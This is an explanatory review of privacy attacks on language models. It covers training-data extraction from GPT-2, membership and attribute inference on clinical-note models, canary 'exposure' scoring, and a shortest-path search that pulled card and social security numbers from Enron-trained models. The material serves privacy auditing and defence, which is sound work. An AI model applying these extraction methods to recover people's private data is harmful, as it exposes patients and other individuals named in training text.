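# Disclosure attacks on pre-trained language models: extracting private attributes and medical records

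## How a language model can reveal the people in its training data

A disclosure attack on a language model is an attempt to learn private facts about people by querying a model whose training text mentioned them. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and its developers train it on very large collections of web pages, books, emails and, in medicine, the notes that doctors and nurses keep on patients. Much of this writing names people. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried OpenAI's GPT-2 and got back one individual's full name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address.

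The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the disclosure of protected health information (PHI), meaning health information linked to an identifiable person. Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021) explain in *KART* that clinical history, test results and genomes all count, and that a name or address becomes PHI when it appears with them. The word "diabetes" in a model's output therefore discloses nothing unless an attacker can link it to a person, which is why hospitals remove names and other identifiers from records before sharing them.

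### Two kinds of model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname or a diagnosis takes several. In the hospital data that Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, the short description of a diagnosis code averaged seven tokens.

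Personal details can enter a language model during pre-training, continued pre-training or fine-tuning. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to improve its predictions of tokens in general text. GPT-2 went through 40 gigabytes of web pages about twelve times. Continued pre-training does the same with text from one field. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3.5-9B model this way on 378,035 identifiable notes on 26,948 family-practice patients. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further on examples of a particular task, such as giving the diagnosis for a described case.

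GPT-2 is an autoregressive model, which means it predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' predicted probabilities. To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and predicts again. An attacker can supply a few words, or none, and collect the output.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) trained BERT, a masked language model, by picking 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, blanking out most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. This suits tasks such as classification, and BERT became the usual choice for work on clinical notes. But it has no natural way to write text from left to right, and it gives no well-defined probability for a phrase of several tokens. Lehman and colleagues ran into both problems. To generate sentences, they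 had to use Gibbs sampling, which builds up a text by repeatedly redrawing its tokens. When they scored diagnoses as candidates for a blank, longer names tended to come out as more likely than shorter ones, so they could only compare diagnoses of equal length.

Attackers mostly prompt GPT-2 to generate text, whereas they ask BERT to fill in blanks or examine its internal representations themselves. Later generative models such as Llama and GPT-4 follow the GPT design, so a finding that BERT leaks little private data does not necessarily apply to them.

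### Log-perplexity

Many attacks depend on measuring how well a model predicts a given text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, use log-perplexity, which they define in bits:

log-perplexity(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁…xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the log-perplexity is 6 bits and the whole text has a probability of 1/64. If the model gave each token a probability of 9/10, the total would be under half a bit. Low values mean that the text is, in the usual phrase, unsurprising to the model. (Work on GPT-2 often reports perplexity instead, which averages over tokens and undoes the logarithm. For the 6-bit text it is 4.)

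A low value does not prove that a text was in the training data. Any good model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" less surprising than "correct horse battery staple", whichever of them it trained on. It is more useful to compare the text's value with those of similar texts that the model did not see. In *The Secret Sharer*, researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data and then scored it alongside versions with other numbers. The planted number scored 14.63 bits and the next most likely number, which differed in one digit, scored 18.56, so the model rated the planted number about fifteen times as probable. The exposure metric turns such a ranking into a single score.

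### Memorisation without overfitting

Carlini and Tramèr's team recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from GPT-2, some of which appeared in only one training document, even though the model showed little overfitting. A model overfits when its loss, the average surprise per token, is far lower on training text than on text held back for testing. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its test loss, and the prevailing view was that such models memorise almost nothing.

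A language model can memorise individual records with little effect on its average loss. If the loss is 100 bits on each of 100,000 records, and the model then memorises 100 of them so well that their loss falls to 10 bits, the average falls by 0.09 bits, less than a tenth of one per cent. Nobody monitoring the average would notice, even though the records of 100 people would be exposed.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on this text, stopping when its loss on held-out text was lowest. Given the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) accordingly treats overfitting as sufficient but not necessary for memorisation.

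An experiment by Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, helps to explain which details a model memorises. They fine-tuned models on invented job applications, each with a "portal number" that followed from other details in the file by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard to learn, they could lower the loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name and ID, which they did. Real phone numbers resemble the hard case, since nothing else in a document predicts them. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss removed much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable details, because they barely affect the average loss used to decide when to stop.

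Some memorisation may be necessary for accuracy. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) reviews theoretical work showing that when data contain many small, unusual groups, a model has to memorise some examples to do well on new ones.

A model can store only a limited amount of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text has room for roughly 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot store the average record. On real text without duplicates, the same researchers found that once the training set was large enough, models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. This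 finding concerns typical passages, so it does not contradict the GPT-2 result. Exceptions include a number that a model stores while retaining almost nothing else, and a diagnosis that hospital staff copy from one note into the next.

### Four attacks

Researchers use "attack" for several different undertakings, which require different access to the model.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker usually sees |
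|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Actual training text | Generated text, often with probabilities to sort memorised from invented passages |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | The probabilities the model assigns to that record |
| Attribute inference | A private fact about a person | Generated text, probabilities for candidate answers, or embeddings |
| Embedding inversion | The text that someone gave the model as input | Embeddings |

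An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text internally. In the smaller version of BERT, it has 768 entries. A company that offers its model only as a service may show users just the generated text. Anyone who downloads a released model has its weights (parameters) and can compute everything in the right-hand column for any text they have.

Membership inference is generally easier than extraction. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, on models from which they could extract nothing. It also reveals less, because the attacker learns only that a person's record was in the training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker must already know a good deal about the person. How much a membership disclosure matters depends on the training set. Ronaghi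 and colleagues included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV, so membership alone would reveal that a person had at least one of them.

Attribute inference does not require the model to reproduce any training text. An attacker can put a person's name in a sentence and see which diagnosis the model rates most likely, or train a small classifier to read the attribute from an embedding. The survey *Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for attacks on embeddings. Such a classifier needs labelled examples, so the attacker has to decide beforehand which facts to look for. Embedding inversion avoids this by trying to recover the whole text. It can expose the people whose documents someone is feeding to the model now, perhaps to store the embeddings in a searchable database, rather than those in its training data,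 so it can work even if the model has memorised nothing.

### Why two studies can disagree

Even studies of the same attack make different assumptions about the attacker. Nakamura and colleagues proposed the KART scheme, which describes each scenario by four factors: the attacker's prior knowledge of the target person, the anonymisation of the training data, any other resources the attacker has, and the target information.

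Two teams can test the same model for leaks and correctly reach opposite conclusions because they assume the attacker has different prior knowledge. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its notes with the names left in, and the notes of an invented patient, Ellen Marsh, record hypertension and hepatitis C. One team assumes an attacker who wants her diagnoses and knows only her name. Prompted with the name, the model outputs hypertension, as it does for almost everybody, so the team reports no leak. The other team assumes the attacker also knows her date of birth, the date of her last visit, her doctor and the clinic, all of which appear on an appointment reminder. Prompted with these details, the model reproduces a passage from her file that includes hepatitis C, so the team reports a serious leak.

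The other factors matter in the same way. Had the hospital removed all names before training, prompting the model with "Ellen Marsh" could at best produce a lucky guess. If the attacker also held a de-identified copy of the notes, they would need only the missing name from the model. An attacker who only wanted to know whether she had ever been a patient there would have an easier task.

Nakamura and colleagues tested eight such scenarios on two BERT models trained on 100,000 hospital notes. They added dummy names to the notes for one model and left names out for the other, then counted how many of the generated name–diagnosis pairs were correct. An attacker who knew the patients' names and had the de-identified notes was right 3.50% of the time against the model trained with names, and 3.14% of the time against the model trained without them. The second model never saw the names, so it could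 not have linked them to diseases, and most of the 3.50% was probably guesswork. Without the de-identified notes, the figures were 1.29% and 1.19%. Attackers who did not know the names got no pairs right.

The scheme does not account for the model under attack. Lehman and colleagues could not recover diagnoses in any meaningful way when their attacker had little more than a name, while Ronaghi and colleagues could when their attacker knew the details of the latest appointment. But the earlier study used BERT and the later one a much larger autoregressive model, so the attacker's prior knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

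### Separating a leak from a good guess

The most common measure in this literature is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a test scores a random true case above a random false one. If two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the true case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A model can score an AUC above 0.5 without revealing anything about individual patients, because guessing common conditions is often enough. If most patients in a hospital have hypertension, a guess that any one of them has it will probably be right. Lehman and colleagues tested a frequency baseline that ranks conditions by how common they are, using no information about the individual patient. It reached an AUC of 0.926, while BERT, prompted with the patient's name, reached 0.614, which is better than chance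 but far below the baseline. The baseline's AUC was high because the average patient had only about 14 of 6,841 possible diagnosis codes and most codes were rare, so almost any list with the common codes at the top will rank a patient's true codes above most of the others. Even so, only 13% of the baseline's top ten codes were correct for the average patient.

An AUC can also understate a risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite Knolle and colleagues' (2026) audit of medical imaging models, in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients.

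Positive predictive value (PPV) is a more practical measure. It is the share of people flagged as having a condition who actually have it, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose an attack flags 80% of people with HIV and 5% of everyone else. In a test group where half the people have HIV, its PPV is 94%. Among 10,000 patients of whom 100 have HIV, it flags 80 of them and 495 others, so its PPV is 14%.

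Ronaghi and colleagues' attacker with appointment details had a PPV of 1.00 for HIV, but 45.5% of patients in the test group had the condition, compared with 0.99% in the training data. The attacker raised no false alarms among roughly a hundred patients without HIV, but it could still have a false-alarm rate of two or three per cent, which would make most of its positive predictions wrong at the lower prevalence. They also computed the PPV only over generated notes that mentioned HIV.

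To guard against lucky guesses, they used a control group of similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. When the attacker knew only public details such as age, sex and occupation, the average AUC was the same for both groups. With the appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data, a difference that guessing from the prompt cannot easily explain.

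## Planted secrets and the exposure metric

A control group of unseen patients helps to separate a leak from a good guess, but real records are still hard to test with. A diagnosis may be predictable from the rest of the note, and researchers seldom know how often a particular detail occurs in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues avoided both problems by planting random numbers, such as 281265017, in the training data. Nothing else in the data predicts a random number, so a model that consistently gives the planted one a higher probability than the alternatives must have memorised it. Researchers call a planted secret like this a canary.

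The planted number is irrelevant to the task the model is learning, and storing it does not improve accuracy, so retaining it is unintended memorisation. Carlini's team released the method in 2018 and published the final version in 2019.

### Planting and ranking a canary

The test has five steps.

1. Choose a format, which is a fixed phrase with blanks in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine empty places. The set of all possible ways to fill the blanks is the randomness space, R. With nine digits it has a billion members.
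2. Draw one member of R at random, with equal chances for all. The completed phrase is the canary.
3. Insert the canary into the training data a chosen number of times. An auditor can plant several canaries at once, some of them a single time and others thousands of times, to see how repetition affects the result.
4. Train the model with the same settings and for the same duration as for real use.
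5. Compute the model's log-perplexity for the canary and for every other phrase that the format allows, and sort the phrases from least to most surprising.

The canary's position in the sorted list is its rank. If s[r] stands for the format s filled in with r, and Px for log-perplexity, then

rank(s[r]) = |{r′ ∈ R : Px(s[r′]) ≤ Px(s[r])}|

A canary's rank is the number of candidates that are at least as probable under the model as the canary. The canary itself is included, so the best possible rank is 1. The number 281265017 had rank 1.

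### From guessing effort to exposure

Carlini and colleagues wanted a score for how much the model helps someone who is trying to guess the secret. Without the model, a guesser can only try the members of R in arbitrary order, and needs |R|/2 attempts on average. With the model, the guesser can start with the least surprising candidate and work down the list, and reaches the canary after exactly as many attempts as its rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of

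(|R|/2) / rank(s[r])

and the base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂|R| − log₂ rank(s[r]) − 1. They dropped the constant 1 for convenience, which leaves the definition of exposure:

exposure(s[r]) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(s[r])

Each extra unit of exposure halves the number of guesses. For a nine-digit number, log₂|R| is about 29.9, and the scale runs as follows.

| Rank among a billion candidates | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
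|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 (the median) | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 | Certain |

The last column follows from the random draw. If a model has retained nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of k or more is about 2 to the power −k. About one such canary in eight will reach an exposure of 3 by chance. An auditor therefore needs several canaries, or several training runs, before treating a low but non-zero score as evidence of memorization.

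The maximum exposure is log₂|R|, where |R| is the size of the randomness space. Carlini and colleagues kept this dependence deliberately, because they considered it more harmful to reveal a secret drawn from a vast number of possibilities than one drawn from a few dozen. Readers therefore need to know the maximum to interpret an exposure value. An exposure of 13.3 indicates complete memorisation of a four-digit PIN, but is far below the maximum for a 16-digit card number.

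### Estimating exposure from a sample

Scoring a billion candidates is slow, and scoring every possible card number is out of the question. Carlini and colleagues offered two shortcuts, both of which start from the observation that rank divided by |R| is simply the share of candidates that surprise the model no more than the canary does:

exposure(s[r]) = −log₂ Pr over t ∈ R [Px(s[t]) ≤ Px(s[r])]

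An auditor can estimate that share by sampling. If 8 out of 1,000 random candidates score as low as the canary, the estimated share is 0.8% and the exposure is about 7. If none does, the exposure is probably around 10 or higher, but the sample can't show how much higher. Sampling is therefore least informative for the most exposed canaries, which matter most.

For those, the team fitted a curve. They assumed that the log-perplexities of all the candidates follow a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one side stretched out. They estimated its shape from a sample, then took the area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity as the share. If ρ is the fitted curve,

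exposure(s[r]) ≈ −log₂ ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken from 0 to Px(s[r])

In the nine-digit experiment they could check this against the measured values for all billion candidates, and it matched closely. A statistical test on a million of them found no significant difference.

Unlike the exact exposure, the fitted version has no upper limit. If the canary's log-perplexity is far below that of every other candidate, the area under the curve to its left is tiny and the estimate can reach 35 or 40, whereas the exact value stops at 29.9. The estimate can therefore distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin. However, it then depends on the extreme tail of the curve, where the auditor has no samples to check it against.

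### Experiments on recurrent networks

The language models in *The Secret Sharer* were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. None was a transformer, the design behind GPT-2, BERT and their successors, and most were very small by present standards. The usual test model had about 600,000 parameters and learned to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, the same five megabytes of financial news that had contained the social security number.

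To find out when memorisation happens, the team measured exposure after every batch of training text. In one run on a tenth of the data, the model saw a canary once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), and the canary's exposure was 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. Exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch containing the canary, then fluctuated or fell until the next time.

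Another run used only 5% of the data, so that the model would soon overfit. Test loss was lowest at epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure also peaked at epoch 10, then fell slightly, although the canary still ranked first. So the model memorised the number while it was learning the language, and a developer who stopped training at the lowest test loss would have stopped when exposure was highest.

How much a model memorises depends on training choices that may barely affect its accuracy. When the team varied the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment), models with 200 LSTM units had an average exposure of 9.0 with batches of 16 and 32.5 with batches of 128, at nearly the same final loss. They also trained many versions of a larger word-level model on 500 megabytes of Wikipedia and inserted a canary of eight random words five times in each version's training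 data. Accuracy and exposure were only weakly related. The most accurate version had memorised the canary well enough for someone to extract it, while others almost as accurate had not. Developers can therefore use exposure to choose, among models that work equally well, one that memorises less.

Google applied the test to Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Its model was an LSTM with millions of parameters, trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words, and the test assumed that an attacker knew the first two and last two, leaving one or three to guess. The team inserted each canary between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion or more training sequences. Canaries inserted the fewest times had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 insertions produced an exposure of only about 10, meaning that the canary ranked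 in roughly the top thousandth of possible canaries. If the vocabulary had 30,000 words, the maximum exposure would be about 15 for one missing word and 45 for three.

The contrast with the Penn Treebank, where a single sentence was enough, is largely due to dilution. A model that makes many passes over five megabytes is trained on the same sentence repeatedly, whereas Smart Compose's model was rarely trained on each canary among billions of other sequences. But the amount of data did not always protect the secret. In a network trained on 100,000 sentence pairs to translate English into Vietnamese, a canary inserted once already had an exposure of about 10, and one inserted four times was completely memorised.

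### Getting the secret out

A canary can rank first without the model producing it. In the nine-digit experiment, the model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so someone who typed the phrase and accepted the most likely continuation would have missed it. Trying every possibility works for nine-digit numbers, but for card numbers it would have taken about 4,100 years on one graphics processor.

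Carlini and colleagues found a faster way by treating the problem as a search for the shortest path through a tree. The root of the tree is the known phrase, and each branch is a possible next token, with a length equal to −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to that token. The total length from the root to a completed phrase is the phrase's log-perplexity, so the shortest path leads to the least surprising phrase. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, always extends the shortest partial path found so far.

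In a small example, the secret has two letters, each a or b. The model gives b a probability of 0.6 as the first letter and a 0.4. After b, both letters have a probability of 0.5, but after a, the letter b has 0.9. Picking the most likely letter at each step leads to a phrase that starts with b and has a probability of 0.3. The search measures each path in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. It also starts with b, at 0.74 bits, and finds that both phrases starting with b total 1.74. Since a on its own is only 1.32 bits, the search goes back to it and finds ab at 1.47. No unfinished path is shorter, so the search returns ab, which has a probability of 0.36. On the nine-digit canary, this method needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

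The search let the team test whether secrets with high exposure can be extracted. They trained a series of models to the same accuracy, with a canary drawn from about 2³⁰ possibilities and memorised to varying degrees. Extraction always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31. The threshold is slightly above 30, the maximum exact exposure, because these were fitted estimates. At an estimate of 30, about one other candidate is expected to score as well as the canary, so extraction may fail. At 33, the expected number of such candidates is one-eighth.

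They then tested real secrets in the Enron corpus, several hundred thousand emails that US regulators released after the company's collapse. Some of the emails include card and social security numbers. The team trained a separate LSTM on the emails of each employee who had sent at least one such number. They measured the exposure of ten secrets and extracted two card numbers, with exposures of 52 and 48, and a social security number, with an exposure of 32. The five other social security numbers had exposures between 10 and 22, and the two other card numbers had exposures of 29 and 36.

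The card number stayed hidden because its exposure of 36 was well below its ceiling of about 53, while the social security number came out because its exposure of 32 exceeded its ceiling of about 30. The Enron test also shows that the metric works on real emails as well as artificial sentences. But the test favored the attacker. Each model had only a few megabytes of one person's mail to learn from, and the team knew the format and surrounding words of each secret and could see the probability of every token. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would often have none of these advantages.

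### Canaries and pre-trained models

Work on planted secrets first used pre-trained models as a source of embeddings. In *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Word Embeddings on Memorization in Neural Networks*, Thomas, Adelani and colleagues (2020) trained a small LSTM on 2,000 Penn Treebank sentences, using embeddings from GloVe, ELMo or BERT. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers, while ELMo and BERT adjust the numbers to the sentence around the word. They inserted either a four-digit PIN or a sentence about an illness, "john is suffering from alzheimers", into the training text.

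After 40 epochs, the illness had an exposure of 5.87 with the smallest GloVe embeddings, 13.39 with ELMo and 14.85 with BERT. For both GloVe and BERT, longer embeddings produced at least as much exposure as shorter ones, which is a concern because developers often prefer longer embeddings for their accuracy. Training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, cut the BERT figures to between 0.12 and 2.20, but it lengthened training with GloVe embeddings from about 12 minutes to 14 hours.

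For the illness, the candidates were all the words in the vocabulary, so the maximum exposure depends on its size. For a vocabulary of 12,921 words the maximum is 13.66, and the longer GloVe embeddings reached 13.65 when the data contained several such sentences. BERT's score of 14.85 implies about 29,500 candidates, presumably because BERT has a larger vocabulary. Both scores therefore represent complete memorisation, and they differ only because the number of candidates differs.

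The illness was also not a properly random secret, because any reasonable model will expect the name of a disease after "is suffering from". If 300 of the 12,921 words were names of diseases and the model merely ranked those first, each would have an exposure of at least 5.4, close to the 5.87 in the GloVe result. The PIN does not have this weakness. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, avoid it for structured patient records by assigning each patient an arbitrary label. Thomas and colleagues put their secrets in the LSTM's training data, never in BERT's. Their experiment therefore shows that a model built on BERT's embeddings can memorise its training data, but not what BERT retained from its own pre-training.

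Auditors now plant canaries directly in transformers' training data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, did so when adapting Pythia, a family of open GPT-style models, to new datasets. They compared the sampling and curve-fitting estimates of exposure and found that the two performed about equally well with 256 unplanted canaries for comparison. They chose sampling because it required less computation. Ranking a canary against 256 others limits measured exposure to about 8 bits, so this method can distinguish a memorised canary from a forgotten one but not a nearly extractable secret from a fully extractable one.

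Canary design has also changed. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that strings of random tokens can be too strange for a model to memorise well, although Carlini and colleagues had advised planting highly unusual text to approximate the worst case. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the Enron emails using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their canaries were emails that Gemma had generated at a high temperature, a setting that makes it pick unlikely words more often. The results look roughly like emails but have odd wording that no other text shares.

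For each design, the researchers made 6,000 canaries, planted half and kept the other half as controls. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary, asked for the next 10, and subtracted the number of controls it completed from the number of planted canaries it completed. This difference was larger for emails generated at moderate temperatures than for any other design, including random tokens, genuine emails held back from training, and a template filled with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. For membership inference, the strangest emails worked best, and random tokens gave weak signals unless each canary occurred 30 times. An auditor who planted only random strings, a few times each, would have underestimated what the model could retain.

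Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether it is safe to publish text generated by the fine-tuned model while keeping the model private. They had the model write 100,000 emails, fine-tuned a second model on those emails alone, and scored the original canaries with the second model. The planted canaries were still distinguishable from the controls, and the second model could complete some of them, but the signal was much weaker than with direct access to the first model.

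### What else is in the training data

A canary's score can depend on more than the size of the secret space. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes while fine-tuning several transformers to turn an input into a target output, such as a rough email into a polished one. This kind of training updates the model based only on its predictions of the output. Each canary's output contained a code. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others the researchers redacted it from the input. At test time they hid the code and ranked it among all 10,000 possible codes, so the maximum exposure was 13.3.

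With the code redacted from the input, exposure in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, reached its maximum for most canaries after 16 appearances. With the code visible, exposure never rose above chance, even after 64 appearances. The model had instead learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers put a different code there, it reproduced the new one. The same happened with GPT-OSS-20B, a larger OpenAI model that they fine-tuned to classify bank customers' queries. Its median exposure was below 1.2 after 64 appearances of a visible code, and at the maximum after 16 of a redacted one. When the input gave the code in a disguised form, such as binary, exposure usually fell in between. Similarly, models memorised Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' portal numbers only when they could not learn to work them out.

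By this logic, a hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise its notes might see little memorisation of a phone number that appears in both the note and the summary. If the hospital removed phone numbers from the notes but missed them in the summaries, the model could lower its loss on those numbers only by learning which patient each one belongs to. But Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure in the visible condition does not guarantee privacy in general.

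Exposure also depended on when canaries appeared in training. Moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure in Qwen3-1.7B from 3.26 to 6.80. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same change raised it from 3.68 to 13.29 when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) stayed constant. When the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it does in many real runs, the effect reversed, and exposure was 1.32 for late canaries and 8.76 for early ones.

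A canary's exposure can also depend on the other canaries in the data. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the ceiling when some of the others appeared more often. By contrast, Thomas and colleagues had mostly found that additional secrets of the same type lowered exposure, perhaps because the model confused them. The two results may not conflict, because the LSTM Thomas and colleagues trained on 2,000 sentences differs from GPT-OSS-20B in many ways. Together, they are a reason to distrust any claim that a model memorises whatever it sees a certain number of times.

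Whether a model appears to have memorized a given canary can depend on the score used. *The Secret Sharer* had already distinguished a canary's rank from what the model outputs, and Schwarzschild and colleagues report exact recovery alongside exposure for this reason. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) documents three cases in which the average surprise over a canary's first few tokens disagreed with the average over all its tokens, or with whether the model could recite the canary.

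The main limit of a canary audit is that it covers only the formats the auditor planted. Schwarzschild and colleagues think that random codes may be reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers or addresses, but consider it a bigger leap to assume that models memorise abstract facts about a person in the same way. They state that their results do not calibrate the risk for natural private records. A diagnosis is much more like an abstract fact than a random code, because it belongs to a small set of common possibilities, hospital staff phrase it in several ways, and it can often be inferred from the rest of the record.

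### Counting attempts instead of ranks

Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a secret. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care more about how many queries an attacker would need to extract it. The usual test of this, called discoverable extraction, gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues the text word for word. Most such tests use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most likely next token at each step and so gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

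Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that testing only a model's greedy continuation can miss memorized text. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. Its greedy continuation matched the next 36 tokens, then went wrong because the correct token was only the second most likely. Every later correct token was the most likely in its place, so choosing the second most likely token once was enough to recover the passage. With a common form of random sampling, the model produced the passage in full 16.2% of the time.

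They therefore proposed a measure with two numbers. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries produce it at least once with a probability of p or more. If a single query succeeds with probability q, then n queries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the Pythia passage, four queries give a better than even chance of extracting it, and 14 give more than 90%. An auditor can compute q without running these queries, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens, which takes one pass through the model. Repeated attempts are realistic when an attacker can check the results, as with a card number. Hayes and colleagues found that greedy tests understated extraction even for modest n and p, and by more for larger models and for texts repeated more often in the training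 data.

The value of q still depends on the sampling settings. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) removes this dependence by assuming the settings most favourable to the attacker. Services often let users restrict the model to its k likeliest tokens at each step. If the correct token is the r-th likeliest, k must be at least r, so the correct token's share of the remaining probability is at most 1/r. Multiplying 1/r over all the tokens of a passage gives an upper limit on the chance of extracting it in one attempt. For the Pythia passage, with one token in second place and all the others in first, the limit is 1/2. The paper expresses such limits in bits, calling a model (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. The Pythia passage's limit of 1/2 corresponds to one bit, or two queries, whereas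 ordinary sampling needs about six.

All these measures assume that a model generates text from left to right. Exposure requires a log-perplexity for the whole secret, which BERT does not naturally provide. An auditor can rank the candidates for one blank if the secret is a single token, but for a longer secret the auditor must choose an order for filling the blanks, and different orders may produce different ranks.

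In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the (n, p) measure to diffusion language models. Like BERT, these models learn to fill in hidden tokens, but they generate text by doing so over several rounds. The adapted measure allows hidden tokens anywhere in the text, multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens across rounds, and averages over several runs because the order in which tokens are filled in varies. The researchers found that more rounds make exact recovery more likely. In one example, a model recovered an email address from its training data when it used the maximum number of rounds, but got it wrong when it filled in all the hidden tokens at once.

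### Applying the metric to natural text

The auditor knows exactly how guessable a canary was, which is not true of any natural text. Before training, every nine-digit number had a one-in-a-billion chance of being the canary, so a high rank afterwards is a clear sign that the model memorized it. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a sentence in a doctor's letter, because there is no definite set of things the doctor might have written instead, and the alternatives were never equally likely.

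Liu and colleagues argue that comparisons with a prior guess can mislead in both directions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and, for short fragments, plotted the fine-tuned model's probability of generating each one against an estimate made without that training. Suppose fine-tuning raises one fragment's probability from 40% to 60%, and another's from one in a billion to one in 100,000. An absolute measure ranks the first as the greater danger because it is easy to extract, even though fine-tuning made it only 1.5 times as likely. A relative measure ranks the second higher because it has become 10,000 times as likely, even though it is still impractical to extract.

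Whether an absolute or a relative measure is right depends on the harm. If a publisher objects to a model that reproduces a famous passage, the absolute probability matters, and it hardly matters that an earlier model could have done the same. For a patient's diagnosis, the relative measure is closer to the concern, because a common diagnosis is easy to guess without the model. But a relative measure is only as good as the estimate of what the attacker could have guessed, and in medicine that estimate varies with the patient's age, the hospital and the rest of the record.

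## Sampling memorised text from GPT-2 and later released models

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 without the list of alternatives that measuring exposure requires. They had the model generate a large amount of text, picked out the passages that looked memorised, and checked whether those passages were in its training data.

They chose GPT-2 because the model and the web pages it was trained on were already public, so the attack would expose little that a search engine could not find. OpenAI had never released the training set, so the team could not tailor the attack to it. They assumed an attacker who can send the model any text and see the probability it gives each token, but cannot inspect its parameters.

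### k-eidetic memorisation

Every language model memorises the spelling of words, and nobody objects to that. To single out the troubling cases, Carlini's team counted how many training documents contain the memorised text. They call a string s extractable from a model f if some prefix c makes s the model's most likely continuation of that length:

s = arg max f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ as long as s

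The string is k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and occurs in at most k of the examples x in the training set X:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

"Eidetic" means photographic. Each of GPT-2's training examples is a whole web page. The MIT licence, a standard text that programmers attach to software, occurs thousands of times in the data, so GPT-2's ability to recite it counts as k-eidetic memorisation only for a very large k. A phone number that GPT-2 memorised from a single page is 1-eidetic memorised.

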